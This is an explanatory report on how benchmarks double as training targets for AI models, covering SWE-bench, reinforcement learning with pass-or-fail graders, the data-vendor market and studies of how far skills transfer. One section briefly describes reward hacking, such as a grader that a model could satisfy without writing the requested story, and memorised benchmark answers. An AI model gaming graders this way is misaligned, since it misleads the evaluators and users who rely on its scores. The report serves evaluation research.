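# How far AI benchmark gains show up in real work when benchmarks are also training targets

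## What benchmarks, training environments and work performance are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A few years ago, benchmarks consisted mostly of short questions with known answers. Many prominent ones now consist of pieces of paid work, such as fixing a bug in a large program or completing an assignment written by a banker or consultant. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from a course on training language models, lists SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, GDPval and APEX as examples.

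Suppose a new model completes 60% of the tasks on such a test, where its predecessor completed 30%. An employer paying for the model wants to know how its own work will change. The model might finish twice as many of the firm's tasks, or it might only save staff a little time on corrections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026, partly to help organisations decide which AI systems to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Developers also now train their models on tasks that have the same form as the tests, so they can easily aim for a higher score directly.

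### One coding task

A Python library for handling dates might crash whenever it processes 29 February. A user would report the crash as an "issue" on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. A maintainer would then write a fix of a few lines and a test that runs the library on a leap day and checks the answer. The fix and the test would enter the project together in a pull request, which is a bundle of changes. Anyone could later recreate the problem by restoring the repository (the project's files and their history) to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. They would then hand over the issue but withhold the fix and the new test.

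In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned real software fixes into benchmark tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and a codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The human fixes averaged about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change.

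The *task* here is the instruction and the condition for success. The *environment* is the software setting in which the model acts: the old version of the repository, an operating system with the right supporting software, and tools for reading files and running commands. The *grader* assigns the score, and here it is a program that applies the patch and runs the tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, like the one for the leap day, must start passing, and pass-to-pass tests must keep passing, so that a fix for February dates does not break March dates. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

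On the full SWE-bench, a rise from 30% to 60% means that the tests pass for about 690 more issues. The score doesn't reflect differences in quality among the patches that pass. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. One researcher pointed out to them that many different patches may pass the same tests, while some reflect much better engineering decisions than others.

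A human expert can also grade a patch by reading it, as can a second model that marks it against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes grading by program as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes human graders as the standard for quality, but slow and expensive. Model graders fall somewhere between the two and need regular checking against human judgement. The choice of grader matters a great deal outside programming, because work such as a market analysis or a slide deck does not come with a test suite.

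People in the industry use these terms loosely. Many use "environment" to mean the setting, tasks and grader together, because companies often build and sell them as a package.

### The same package as test and as training

Harbor, software from the team behind Terminal-Bench, stores each task as a folder. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the folder contains an instruction file, a specification for building the environment, a reference solution, and a test script. The script must write a number, the reward, to a file.

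The folder doesn't specify how that number is used. An evaluator can average it over all the tasks to get a benchmark score, or a developer can pass it to a training algorithm to change the model. Harbor's main command can run evaluations or generate "rollouts", the recorded attempts from which a model learns. In Harbor's *Motivation*, the team say they were surprised, after releasing Terminal-Bench, to find people using it for training. Other toolmakers have since designed for both uses from the start. Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* is a library for writing environments that can be used for training or evaluation, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, documents a way to load Harbor's folders for either purpose.

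SWE-bench shows what a set of tasks needs before it can serve as both a benchmark and a training environment. Jimenez and colleagues released about 19,000 extra tasks for training, from 37 other projects, but these included only the issues and the human fixes. The tasks couldn't be run, so a model could only learn to imitate the fixes. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, supplied the missing parts. They ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on new repositories, spent about 200 hours getting old versions of the software to work, and used SWE-bench's validation script to confirm that each human fix passed more tests than the original code. This produced 2,438 runnable tasks from 11 projects. None of the 11 appears in SWE-bench, a precaution against contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in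 a model's training data. The tasks were therefore new, but their format was the same as SWE-bench's, and much of what follows depends on how much the difference in tasks matters.

### How scored attempts change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. For the leap-day bug, the model might make 64 attempts, each in a fresh copy of the environment. The grader gives 1 to an attempt that passes the tests and 0 to one that fails. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps taken in successful attempts more likely and those taken in failed attempts less likely. The model does not need to be shown a correct fix. The process then repeats with other tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes this kind of training, with 16 tasks at a time,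 64 attempts at each, and SWE-Gym as one of the two sources of tasks.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version of the method, weights each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of the 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

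One can put a number on this. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts will include both successes and failures only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from their interviewees, several of whom wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they considered a task worth training on. One suggested retiring a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, discards every task on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, and draws new ones until the batch is full. Fewer tasks give mixed results as training goes on because, as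 *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) observes, easy tasks drift to all-correct while hard ones stay all-wrong. A developer who wants to keep training therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

The rule applies to methods that compare attempts with one another under pass-or-fail grading. *NGRPO* (2025) argues that groups in which every attempt failed contain usable information, which the standard method discards. A developer can also train the model to imitate a single good attempt, a technique called supervised fine-tuning, which does not require a mix of passes and failures.

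### Hill-climbing

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without training on anything that resembles the benchmark. One way is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or its training data and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. A team might train ten versions of a model, each on a different mixture of data, run them all on SWE-bench, keep the best mixture and start again from there. No SWE-bench task has entered the training data, but after enough rounds the team has made many decisions about the model based on SWE-bench scores, including some that helped only on SWE-bench.

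According to Lambert, AI companies repeatedly adjust their models to raise scores on about 50 priority evaluations, then publish results on the public ones at the end. They do not disclose which public benchmarks they optimized for and which they held back as a fair check, so outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of score apart.

Anthropic openly recommends the practice. Its guide advises teams to write tests that their system mostly fails, so that there is room to improve, and to keep those tests to catch regressions once the system passes nearly all of them. It also warns that a task with a pass rate of zero over many attempts is usually broken. Environment builders told Barber and Denain much the same about training tasks. The advice is similar because tasks that every model passes, or that none does, can't be used to rank models or to train them. A good benchmark therefore has roughly the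 difficulty that a trainer is looking for. Lambert summarizes where the tools are heading as "write it once, hillclimb and measure with it."

Whether raising a benchmark score improves a model depends on what the benchmark tests. Anthropic gives an example from its work on web search. A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team had to add questions that the model should answer from memory, and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

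### What "real-world work performance" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three different things, and a model may do well on one of them and badly on another.

People often use "work performance" to mean the quality of a single deliverable, such as a patch, a memo or a spreadsheet. The natural way to assess this is a blind comparison, in which someone experienced in the occupation sees a model's version and a professional's version of the same assignment, without knowing which is which, and judges which is better, or whether either is fit to use. For the leap-day bug, a maintainer would read the patch and decide whether to accept it. This meaning is the closest to a benchmark, but it leaves out much of the job, because someone has already noticed the problem, narrowed it down and described it clearly, and someone else will deal with whatever goes wrong afterwards.

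A stricter meaning is the completion of a whole job without rescue. The employer hands over what a client would, vague parts included, and counts the jobs that are accepted without a person stepping in to correct, restart or finish them. A maintainer's job on the leap-day bug would include working out whether the report describes a bug at all, asking the user which version they run, and answering a reviewer's objections. Measuring performance in this sense requires a log of every human intervention. A model may satisfy 90% of the criteria on an average task and still hand in very little that a client could use as it stands, so the full pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion, is more useful to an employer than the average share of criteria met. The test also needs repeated runs to show how reliable the system is. According to Anthropic's guide, a system that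 succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Even at 95%, ten jobs in a row all come out right only about 60% of the time, if the failures are independent.

The employer's accountant would ask how the model affects what the firm ships or sells, and at what cost. Inspecting deliverables can't answer that. The best evidence would come from comparing teams that have the model with similar teams that do not, ideally assigned at random, on a measure that nobody trained the model to raise. The comparison has to include the hours staff spend checking the model's work as part of the cost of using it. Anthropic's guide lists A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, but the outcomes it mentions, such as whether users stay, matter first to the company selling the product and are weak evidence of the effect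 on the customer's business.

How much a model raises a firm's output can depend on more than the quality of its work. If writing code takes up 30% of the time between a customer's request and the finished release, a model that halves the writing time shortens the total by only 15%. Conversely, even a mediocre draft may raise output if it costs almost nothing and a person can check it in a minute.

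### Two claims to test

The complaint that AI developers "teach to the test" combines two claims that need separate evidence.

One possibility is that benchmarks lead to training sets. A test becomes prominent, and developers and their suppliers then build training tasks modeled on it. The shared format makes this easy, but doesn't show that it happens or how often. Dates, reused code and testimony from the people who build and buy the tasks would help establish that, but other explanations would also have to be ruled out. Lambert holds that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their moment, in which case the influence runs at least partly from training to test. Or both may reflect commercial demand, since coding is a large market and anyone would want to measure it and train for it.

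The other claim is that this weakens the link between scores and work, so that a ten-point rise now goes with a smaller improvement at work than it would have if developers had not trained models on tasks of that kind. Neither the benchmark's prominence nor the amount of training can establish this, because a model that has practised on two thousand real bugs may simply have become better at fixing bugs, in which case the higher score is accurate. Defenders of such training say that this is how models become useful in the first place. A better test would take two models with the same score, only one of them heavily trained on tasks in the benchmark's format, and give both work that neither had seen. If the heavily trained model did worse, the score would have become a less reliable guide to real work. A gap between scores and work is weaker evidence, because the gap may have been just as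 wide before anyone trained for the test.

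## How a benchmark becomes training data

A company that builds a hard test of contract review has to find lawyers who can write assignments, set up software in which a model can attempt them, and decide how to grade the results. It then has most of what it needs to sell material for training models in contract review. Several data vendors (companies that sell training tasks, environments or expert-written data to AI developers) now both build benchmarks and sell training material, and some advertise that they do.

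### From task to sale

Sean Cai, who runs private evaluations of AI models, described the process in order to criticise it. According to Cai's talk *State of Data* (2026), a vendor

1. hires experts in a field and uses chat to generate plausible tasks;
2. has the experts solve the tasks;
3. selects the cases in which a model's answer diverges from the expert's;
4. packages those cases as a difficult benchmark;
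5. sells data intended to raise scores on that same benchmark.

Cai objects to Type 2 data, his term for material that experts produce to order. Type 1 data comes from work that people were doing anyway, such as changes to a codebase or recordings of someone using a program. He accepts that Type 2 data can teach a model the basics, but he doubts that a plausible exercise reproduces professional work, and he alleges that suppliers routinely pass it off as Type 1. He describes the arrangement as Goodhart's law with a commercial incentive. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target, and here the firm that sets the target also sells the means of hitting it. Cai has a commercial interest too, as he ended the talk by announcing a venture that helps companies make money from their own workflow data.

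The third step largely determines what a score on the finished benchmark means. Suppose experts write 1,000 tasks and the best current model solves 700. If the vendor publishes only the other 300, that model starts at zero, even though it solved 70% of the original tasks. Its score may then rise without any improvement in the model, because a model that failed a task once may pass it on a second run. Cai argues that the benchmark's difficulty may reflect the vendor's selection more than the demands of real work. Still, test-makers have a good reason to select harder tasks. According to Surge AI, a large data vendor, scores on easy benchmarks cluster near the top and no longer show which model is better.

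The fifth step is worthwhile only if developers care about the score. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, told an audience of company founders and engineers that his customers want to be at the frontier on a given leaderboard. In the 2026 talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he said Mercor starts from what that position is worth to them, then works out a price per task and the number of tasks that should get them there. His account fits with *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), an academic study of the benchmarks that developers highlight, which argues that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

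### GDP.pdf

Surge AI has documented nearly the whole sequence for one of its own benchmarks. GDP.pdf, which it launched in April 2026, consists of questions about manuals, wiring diagrams, blueprints and other professional documents. Experts wrote the questions, and Surge kept only those that two strong models both failed. No model tested in the original paper passed more than 15% of them.

In June, Surge AI announced that Anthropic had cited the GDP.pdf benchmark in the system card (the report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, it announced that OpenAI had included the benchmark in its GPT-5.6 release, with a score of 30.7%. By the autumn, Surge had trained Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, on 1,465 GDP.pdf tasks. The model's full pass rate on the public tasks, which Surge had excluded from training, rose from 11.0% to 24.5%.

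Surge AI's catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, offers expert-written prompts based on "the PDFs that run the economy". Surge advertises the whole range with the line "Published gains on public benchmarks", and lets selected developers train on a full dataset first and pay only if it improves the metrics that matter.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can become a training product within six months, but much weaker evidence about the models most people use. Surge did the training itself, and does not report that OpenAI or Anthropic bought any GDP.pdf tasks. GPT-5.6 may have doubled the earlier best score because it was a better model. Surge also reports gains for Kimi on GDPval, a quite different test, so Kimi may have learned more from the tasks than how to pass GDP.pdf.

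The vendor Turing produces programming benchmarks and training data in a single pipeline. In *SWE-Bench++* (2025), Wang, Ramalho and colleagues convert GitHub pull requests into 11,133 benchmark tasks. Tasks that strong models fail are evidence that the benchmark is hard. The last step of the pipeline also produces worked solutions to these tasks, which can be used to train a model.

### From labels to environments

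In Foody's account, vendors in the early 2020s sold developers simpler, crowdsourced data: sample answers for a model to imitate, and votes on which of two responses was better. Around 2024, developers began to want lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers who could write tests and rubrics. In 2025, they also began buying environments that contained copies of workplace software and the messages and files of an invented company.

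The suppliers also changed. The industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Scale AI, long one of the largest contractors, had revenues above $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several other developers stopped buying from it so that Meta would not learn which data they wanted most. By January 2026, more than 35 companies had been founded to sell environments.

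Tasks were used for both training and measurement before the environments existed. In 2022 Surge AI described how it had written GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, for OpenAI. The stated goal was both to train language models and to measure their reasoning. The trade in such tasks has since grown, and the tasks now resemble jobs.

### What buyers pay for

Barber and Denain interviewed people in this market and found that developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. Developers also use them as benchmarks and to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. One founder had noticed that developers trailing the leaders tend to favour imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

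An employee of one environment start-up estimated that requests for training are perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. This is one person's impression of one firm's orders, and it doesn't cover the number of tasks or the amount of money involved. Still, it suggests that a vendor that has produced a benchmark earns most of its income from training.

| Purchase | Price | Who gave the figure |
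|---|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Contract with a start-up | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases; often $1 million or more per quarter | A researcher and a founder, to Barber and Denain |

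Two founders independently said that exclusive rights to a set of tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. A vendor would ask about that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same tasks to four or five developers. Competing developers may therefore train their models on the same non-exclusive set.

Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Most of those tasks presumably cost much less than the $2,000 he mentioned for legal tasks. At that price, one such customer would spend $1.2 billion a year, and his host put Mercor's total annualized revenue at about $2 billion.

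Buyers are particular about how difficult tasks are. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that the model must occasionally succeed at a task, but one suggested a mixture in which the model passes some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never. Tasks that the model never passes can become learnable as training goes on, and a vendor can show that they are solvable by having a second expert attempt them blind. Foody's ideal is a task that the model fails on a single attempt but gets right once or twice in 16 attempts. Cheap tasks can be a false economy, because the environment company Mechanize puts the computing cost of training at about $2,400 per task, more than most tasks cost to buy.

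A vendor has to keep replacing its tasks to stay in business. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger Ben Anderson argues that once models have a skill, the value of the data that teaches it falls towards zero, because the models can produce such data themselves. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner, Surge's vice-president of product, gives a hypothetical example of the cost of keeping up. If 1,000 coding tasks take 60 hours each, and the engineers who write them cost $500,000 a year, the set costs $15 million. Replacing a third of it every year, as models outgrow it, costs another $5 million annually. These figures come from a company that charges for quality, but if real costs are close to them, a vendor has a strong incentive to have the same experts produce both a benchmark and a training product. Low benchmark scores by the latest models also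 show buyers that the vendor can still write tasks those models fail.

### Evaluations as products

Mercor has been open about its view that evaluation and training data are one business. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025), Foody wrote that "Evals are the new PRD". A PRD, or product requirements document, sets out what a new product must do, so in his view researchers build a model to meet the test. He also argued that environments can be used both to train and to evaluate models, and that the main barrier to using AI agents across the economy is building evaluations for everything. In his 2026 talk, Foody said that graders such as rubrics and unit tests also work "either for evals or for training".

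Foody regards this as the way to make models useful. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, he complained that researchers had been chasing academic tests unrelated to what customers want. Because researchers improve scores on any good test very quickly, he would rather give them one that matters. He most wants outside experts to provide tests that models do badly on and that correspond to a lot of economic value. For APEX, its benchmark of professional work, Mercor surveyed hundreds of experts about how they divide their time, then had them write assignments and rubrics for each activity.

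That procedure answers part of Cai's criticism, because it ties the tasks to what professionals report doing at work. But the tasks are still exercises that experts write on request. Heiner, whose employer competes with Mercor, says the files in some APEX tasks contradict the rubric, so a model loses marks for reading the files correctly. Mercor has trained a model on 1,800 tasks from APEX-Agents, a successor to APEX, and Foody reports large gains.

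Other vendors organise their products by benchmark. Toloka's late-2026 catalogue, *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game*, gives the number of tasks, the pass rates of well-known models and a list of "related benchmarks" in its entries for digital work. One product has 200 private tasks that follow the format and taxonomy of Terminal-Bench Science. Another has 1,500 tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passes these tasks between one and five times in eight. Under the formula from Plyusov and colleagues, a model with a true pass rate in that range would get both successes and failures in at least 66% of groups of eight attempts, which makes the tasks close to ideal for reinforcement learning. Customers can set some of the graders looser for training and stricter for evaluation.

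In one catalogue entry, Toloka licenses 1,300 coding tasks for evaluation or training and notes that it also uses them in Toloka Arena, its own comparison of models. A developer could therefore buy the tasks Arena uses to compare models, and the catalogue gives no rule for scoring a model whose developer has done so.

Product names make the link between benchmarks and training data even clearer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and experts grade the results by blind comparison with a professional's work. Surge sells a product called GDPval-Verified. Snorkel AI's *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* offers thousands of similar assignments in Harbor's folder format, "to train and evaluate", and advertises that Claude Fable 5.1 passes only 15.8% of them. Turing sells data for raising scores on Humanity's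 Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Revelo, a smaller vendor, publishes results on difficult coding tasks and invites model developers to contact it about training datasets.

These catalogues show that vendors expect customers to choose products by benchmark, but not how many customers do so or how much of a developer's training data comes from such products.

### How far the pattern extends

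Two co-founders of OpenAI have said that benchmarks influence what AI developers train on, though neither named a benchmark and the training set that followed it. Andrej Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", and so are open to reinforcement learning as soon as they appear. He added that teams at AI developers inevitably build environments next to the small areas that benchmarks occupy. Ilya Sutskever made a milder claim in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that researchers want the scores to look good at release, so they "take inspiration from the evals" when they choose what to train on, and he thought this often happened inadvertently.

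The pattern of benchmark-makers selling the matching data does not hold for a large share of well-known tests. The 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines into an index of model ability include vendor-built tests such as APEX-Agents, but also academic question sets, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, chess problems and a test based on the card game Earthborne Rangers.

An academic origin does little to stop a prominent benchmark from attracting training data. Toloka lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, among the benchmarks related to its science data. SWE-bench's academic creators now direct readers to a second training dataset, SWE-smith, for building their own models. Prime Intellect packages SWE-bench and several search benchmarks as training tasks with their original scoring methods. Chess puzzles, by contrast, appear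 in neither Toloka's catalogue nor Surge's, most likely because data that improves a model's coding has much more commercial value to its developer than data that improves its chess.

Having an outside body run the test also does little to stop developers from training for it. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 evaluations itself, including SWE-bench Verified. Independent testing keeps a developer from choosing favourable conditions or reporting only its best run, but not from training on similar tasks. Keeping the questions private helps more because nobody can memorise them, but a vendor can still copy the format, as Toloka has done with Terminal-Bench Science.

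Some developers take care to keep test material out of their training. When Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, evaluated a new model on SWE-Bench Pro, it checked that the test shared no repositories with its training tasks (*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*). Pan and colleagues took the same precaution with SWE-Gym. This prevents the crudest form of teaching to the test, but developers can still train on thousands of tasks with the same structure and the same kind of grader, which is the practice Karpathy describes.

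There is also good evidence that much training data is not based on any benchmark. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser on the customer's behalf. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for whatever is valuable and quantifiable, and that office software is both. The coding company Cursor can build tasks from its users' activity. Cai noticed that Anthropic bought cybersecurity data in January and biology data in March and April, and released products in those fields two or three months later, though he only infers the connection. In these cases the developer seems to have started from something it wanted to sell, so the publication date of a benchmark in the same field would be weak evidence about what caused the training.

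### What developers keep to themselves

Training records would settle many of these questions, but the companies that hold them rarely publish them. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a paper from the open-data project OpenThoughts, notes that the best models often rely on proprietary datasets about which little or nothing is public. Kourabi and Patel report that environment companies mostly keep their products closed and sell them under exclusive contracts. According to Barber and Denain, developers gave up some outside purchases and began to build more tasks in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Even the founder of one environment company could not say how much customers used its environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to collect examples for imitation.

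Developers often publish scores without the information needed to interpret them. Heiner says that his team got a Claude Opus model to continue SWE-bench Verified prompts word for word and to reproduce answers. He adds that Anthropic reported a SWE-bench score for Opus 4.8 without disclosing the contamination. Heiner's company sells rival benchmarks, and memorising test items is different from legitimately training on similar tasks. To judge the effect of such training, an outsider would need to know how many tasks in the benchmark's format a developer trained on, who supplied them and when, and what the model scored beforehand.

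## What a rising benchmark score can consist of

If a developer trains a model on several thousand tasks that resemble a benchmark and its score on that benchmark rises from 40% to 70%, the model may have become better at the work itself or learned skills that help only on that kind of test. It may also have memorized some of the answers or found ways to satisfy the grader without doing the tasks. All four can contribute to the same gain, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

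### Four sources of a gain

Transferable skill improves results on work that looks different from the training tasks. A model that has learned to write its own check before submitting a bug fix should do better both on SWE-bench and on a private codebase in another programming language.

Design-specific skill raises scores on tasks that share the benchmark's tools, file layout, style of request and grader, but does little elsewhere. Heiner gives an example from AutomationBench, in which models do office tasks through business software. One check accepted only one phone number format, which the instructions did not specify. By his account, Claude Fable did the task correctly 80% of the time but scored 20%, because it chose other valid formats. Training against that check could raise Fable's score on the task from 20% to 80% just by teaching it the expected format.

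Leakage is the part of a gain that comes from contamination, when a model has memorized enough of a test item to score better on it. Such gains are limited to the memorized items. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in models' training data, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to near-identical versions.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Heiner describes a grader for a story-writing request that counted how often one letter appeared but never checked whether the answer was a story, so a model could get full marks without writing one.

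It is often hard to tell whether a skill is transferable or design-specific. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) of Surge AI trained an open-weight NVIDIA model on questions about professional charts. During training, the model could run Python code and enlarge parts of the image. Its accuracy on Surge's Chartography benchmark rose from 39.4% to 50.6% with those tools, but only from 15.9% to 16.1% without them.

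So the model had barely improved at reading charts by eye, but it had learned to measure them. In a repeat of the test with tools, the share of attempts that contained no measuring code fell from 38.7% to 12.0%. Measuring a bar's height is better than guessing it, so a firm that gives the model similar tools should benefit. A firm whose staff paste charts into a chat window without those tools would see almost no change.

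### Telling the sources apart

An evaluator can estimate the mixture by testing a model before and after training on the public benchmark, on fresh tasks written to the same design, and on a different test of the same work. The numbers here are invented:

| Test | Gain in points | What can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 30 | Leakage, design-specific skill, transferable skill |
| Fresh tasks of the same design | 22 | Design-specific skill, transferable skill |
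| Different test of the same work | 8 | Transferable skill |

Remembered answers help only on the public benchmark, so leakage accounts for about 8 points of the gain (30 − 22). Familiarity with the design helps on the fresh tasks but not on the different test, so it accounts for 14 points (22 − 8). The remaining 8 points transfer to the different test.

This subtraction works only if the same improvement in the model would add the same number of points to each of the three tests. Suppose the different test is harder, so that an improvement worth 2 points on the public benchmark adds only 1 point there. Its 8-point gain then corresponds to 16 points on the public benchmark, and the design-specific part shrinks from 14 points to 6. A test on which the model already scored 95% would also make the design-specific part look too large, because the score could rise by at most 5 points.

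The calculation also assumes that the fresh tasks are new to the model, that the different test covers the same work without sharing the benchmark's quirks, and that the sources' contributions can be added together. They may not be additive, since a model could need both a remembered detail and real skill to pass a task. On a test of 100 tasks, chance also gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is more than the 8 points assigned to leakage.

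The table has no row for reward hacking. A trick that works on one grader will usually work on fresh tasks with the same grader, so its points would be counted among the 14 for design-specific skill. If the different test used a similar grader, some could also be mistaken for transfer. To find these points, people or a stricter grader can re-mark a sample of the answers. If they rejected answers worth 4 of the 14 points, 10 would remain for design-specific skill.

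### The APEX-Agents experiment

In January 2026, Mercor published a result for fresh tasks of the same design, from its work with Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes using fewer than 1,000 tasks to improve an open model on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks that imitate the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each benchmark task takes place in a "world" containing the files and software of an invented company.

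None of the 874 training tasks or the 50 worlds they are set in appears in the benchmark. Applied Compute trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on the tasks in a single pass, using only reinforcement learning. It held out two worlds in each field to check that the model was not just fitting the training tasks.

Before training, GLM 4.6 had a full pass rate of 3.8% on a single attempt and met 12.1% of the criteria on average. After training, both figures had nearly doubled, and the full pass rate on the legal tasks had tripled. But 3.8% is only about 18 of the 480 tasks, so nearly doubling it means passing somewhat fewer than 18 more. For comparison, Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, although it has revised the benchmark since January.

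The test worlds were companies the model had never encountered, so memorised training tasks can't explain the result. In one legal task, the untrained model took the documents at face value and wrote a memo wrongly clearing a company's payouts to shareholders. The trained model worked as an employer would want. It read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with short programs and found that one shareholder had received too much.

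But the training and test tasks came from the same company and covered the same three professions, with the same kinds of files, software and rubrics. The experiment therefore corresponds to the 22-point row of the invented example. Without an equivalent of the 8-point row, nobody can say how much of the gain would appear elsewhere, and the January report gave no results on other benchmarks.

Mercor's *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes training GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. Before this training, the model ran code in 19% of its attempts at APEX-Agents. Afterward, it did so in 98%. Its scores on two tests of academic knowledge barely changed.

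In April, Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, reported that the trained GLM-4.7 had also improved on three work-like tests:

- on GDPval, the share of its work that judges rated at least as good as a professional's rose from 55.0% to 62.7%;
- on Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across many software tools, its score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%;
- on APEX, Mercor's test of professional reasoning without tools, it rose from 52.5% to 58.2%.

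On APEX, the model's largest gains included medicine, which was not in the training data. Its finance score fell slightly, even though the training data included banking. This pattern is hard to explain by knowledge of a field, but it fits Robinson's suggestion that the model had picked up general habits, such as keeping important details in its final answer. The evidence is still thin, because Robinson ran GDPval only once and Mercor sells the training data.

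The February comparison was also flawed because the trained and untrained models ran in different harnesses, the programs that pass instructions and tool results to a model. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), engineers raised an untrained model's average score on these tasks from 22.74% to 28.69% by repairing faulty tools and making other changes to the harness. They estimated that a round of training would have added about as much. They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, whose full pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The trained models kept most of their improvement in a very different harness, which makes it less likely that they had only learned the quirks of one program.

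### What happens on other tests

Researchers who do not sell training data have found less transfer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen models in one environment at a time, then tested them in all five: an online shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Training the smaller model in the household raised its success rate there from 13% to 92%, but its average gain in the other four was only 5 points. Training the larger model in the grid world cut its score in the online shop from 29% to 10%.

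The models did learn their training environments thoroughly. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard shopping tasks from 17% to 78%. A developer who tested that model only on new shopping tasks would have concluded that it generalised very well.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and several universities, found in preliminary experiments that as training went on, scores on unfamiliar environments fell while scores on the training environment rose. Skills tended to transfer better from environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to the training tasks also improved transfer. Realism was not the main factor. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than practice in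 a more realistic household did.

This matters to anyone who hopes that models will learn useful skills from a test because it resembles office work. But the models in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models Mercor trained, and the environments were much simpler than a bank's files.

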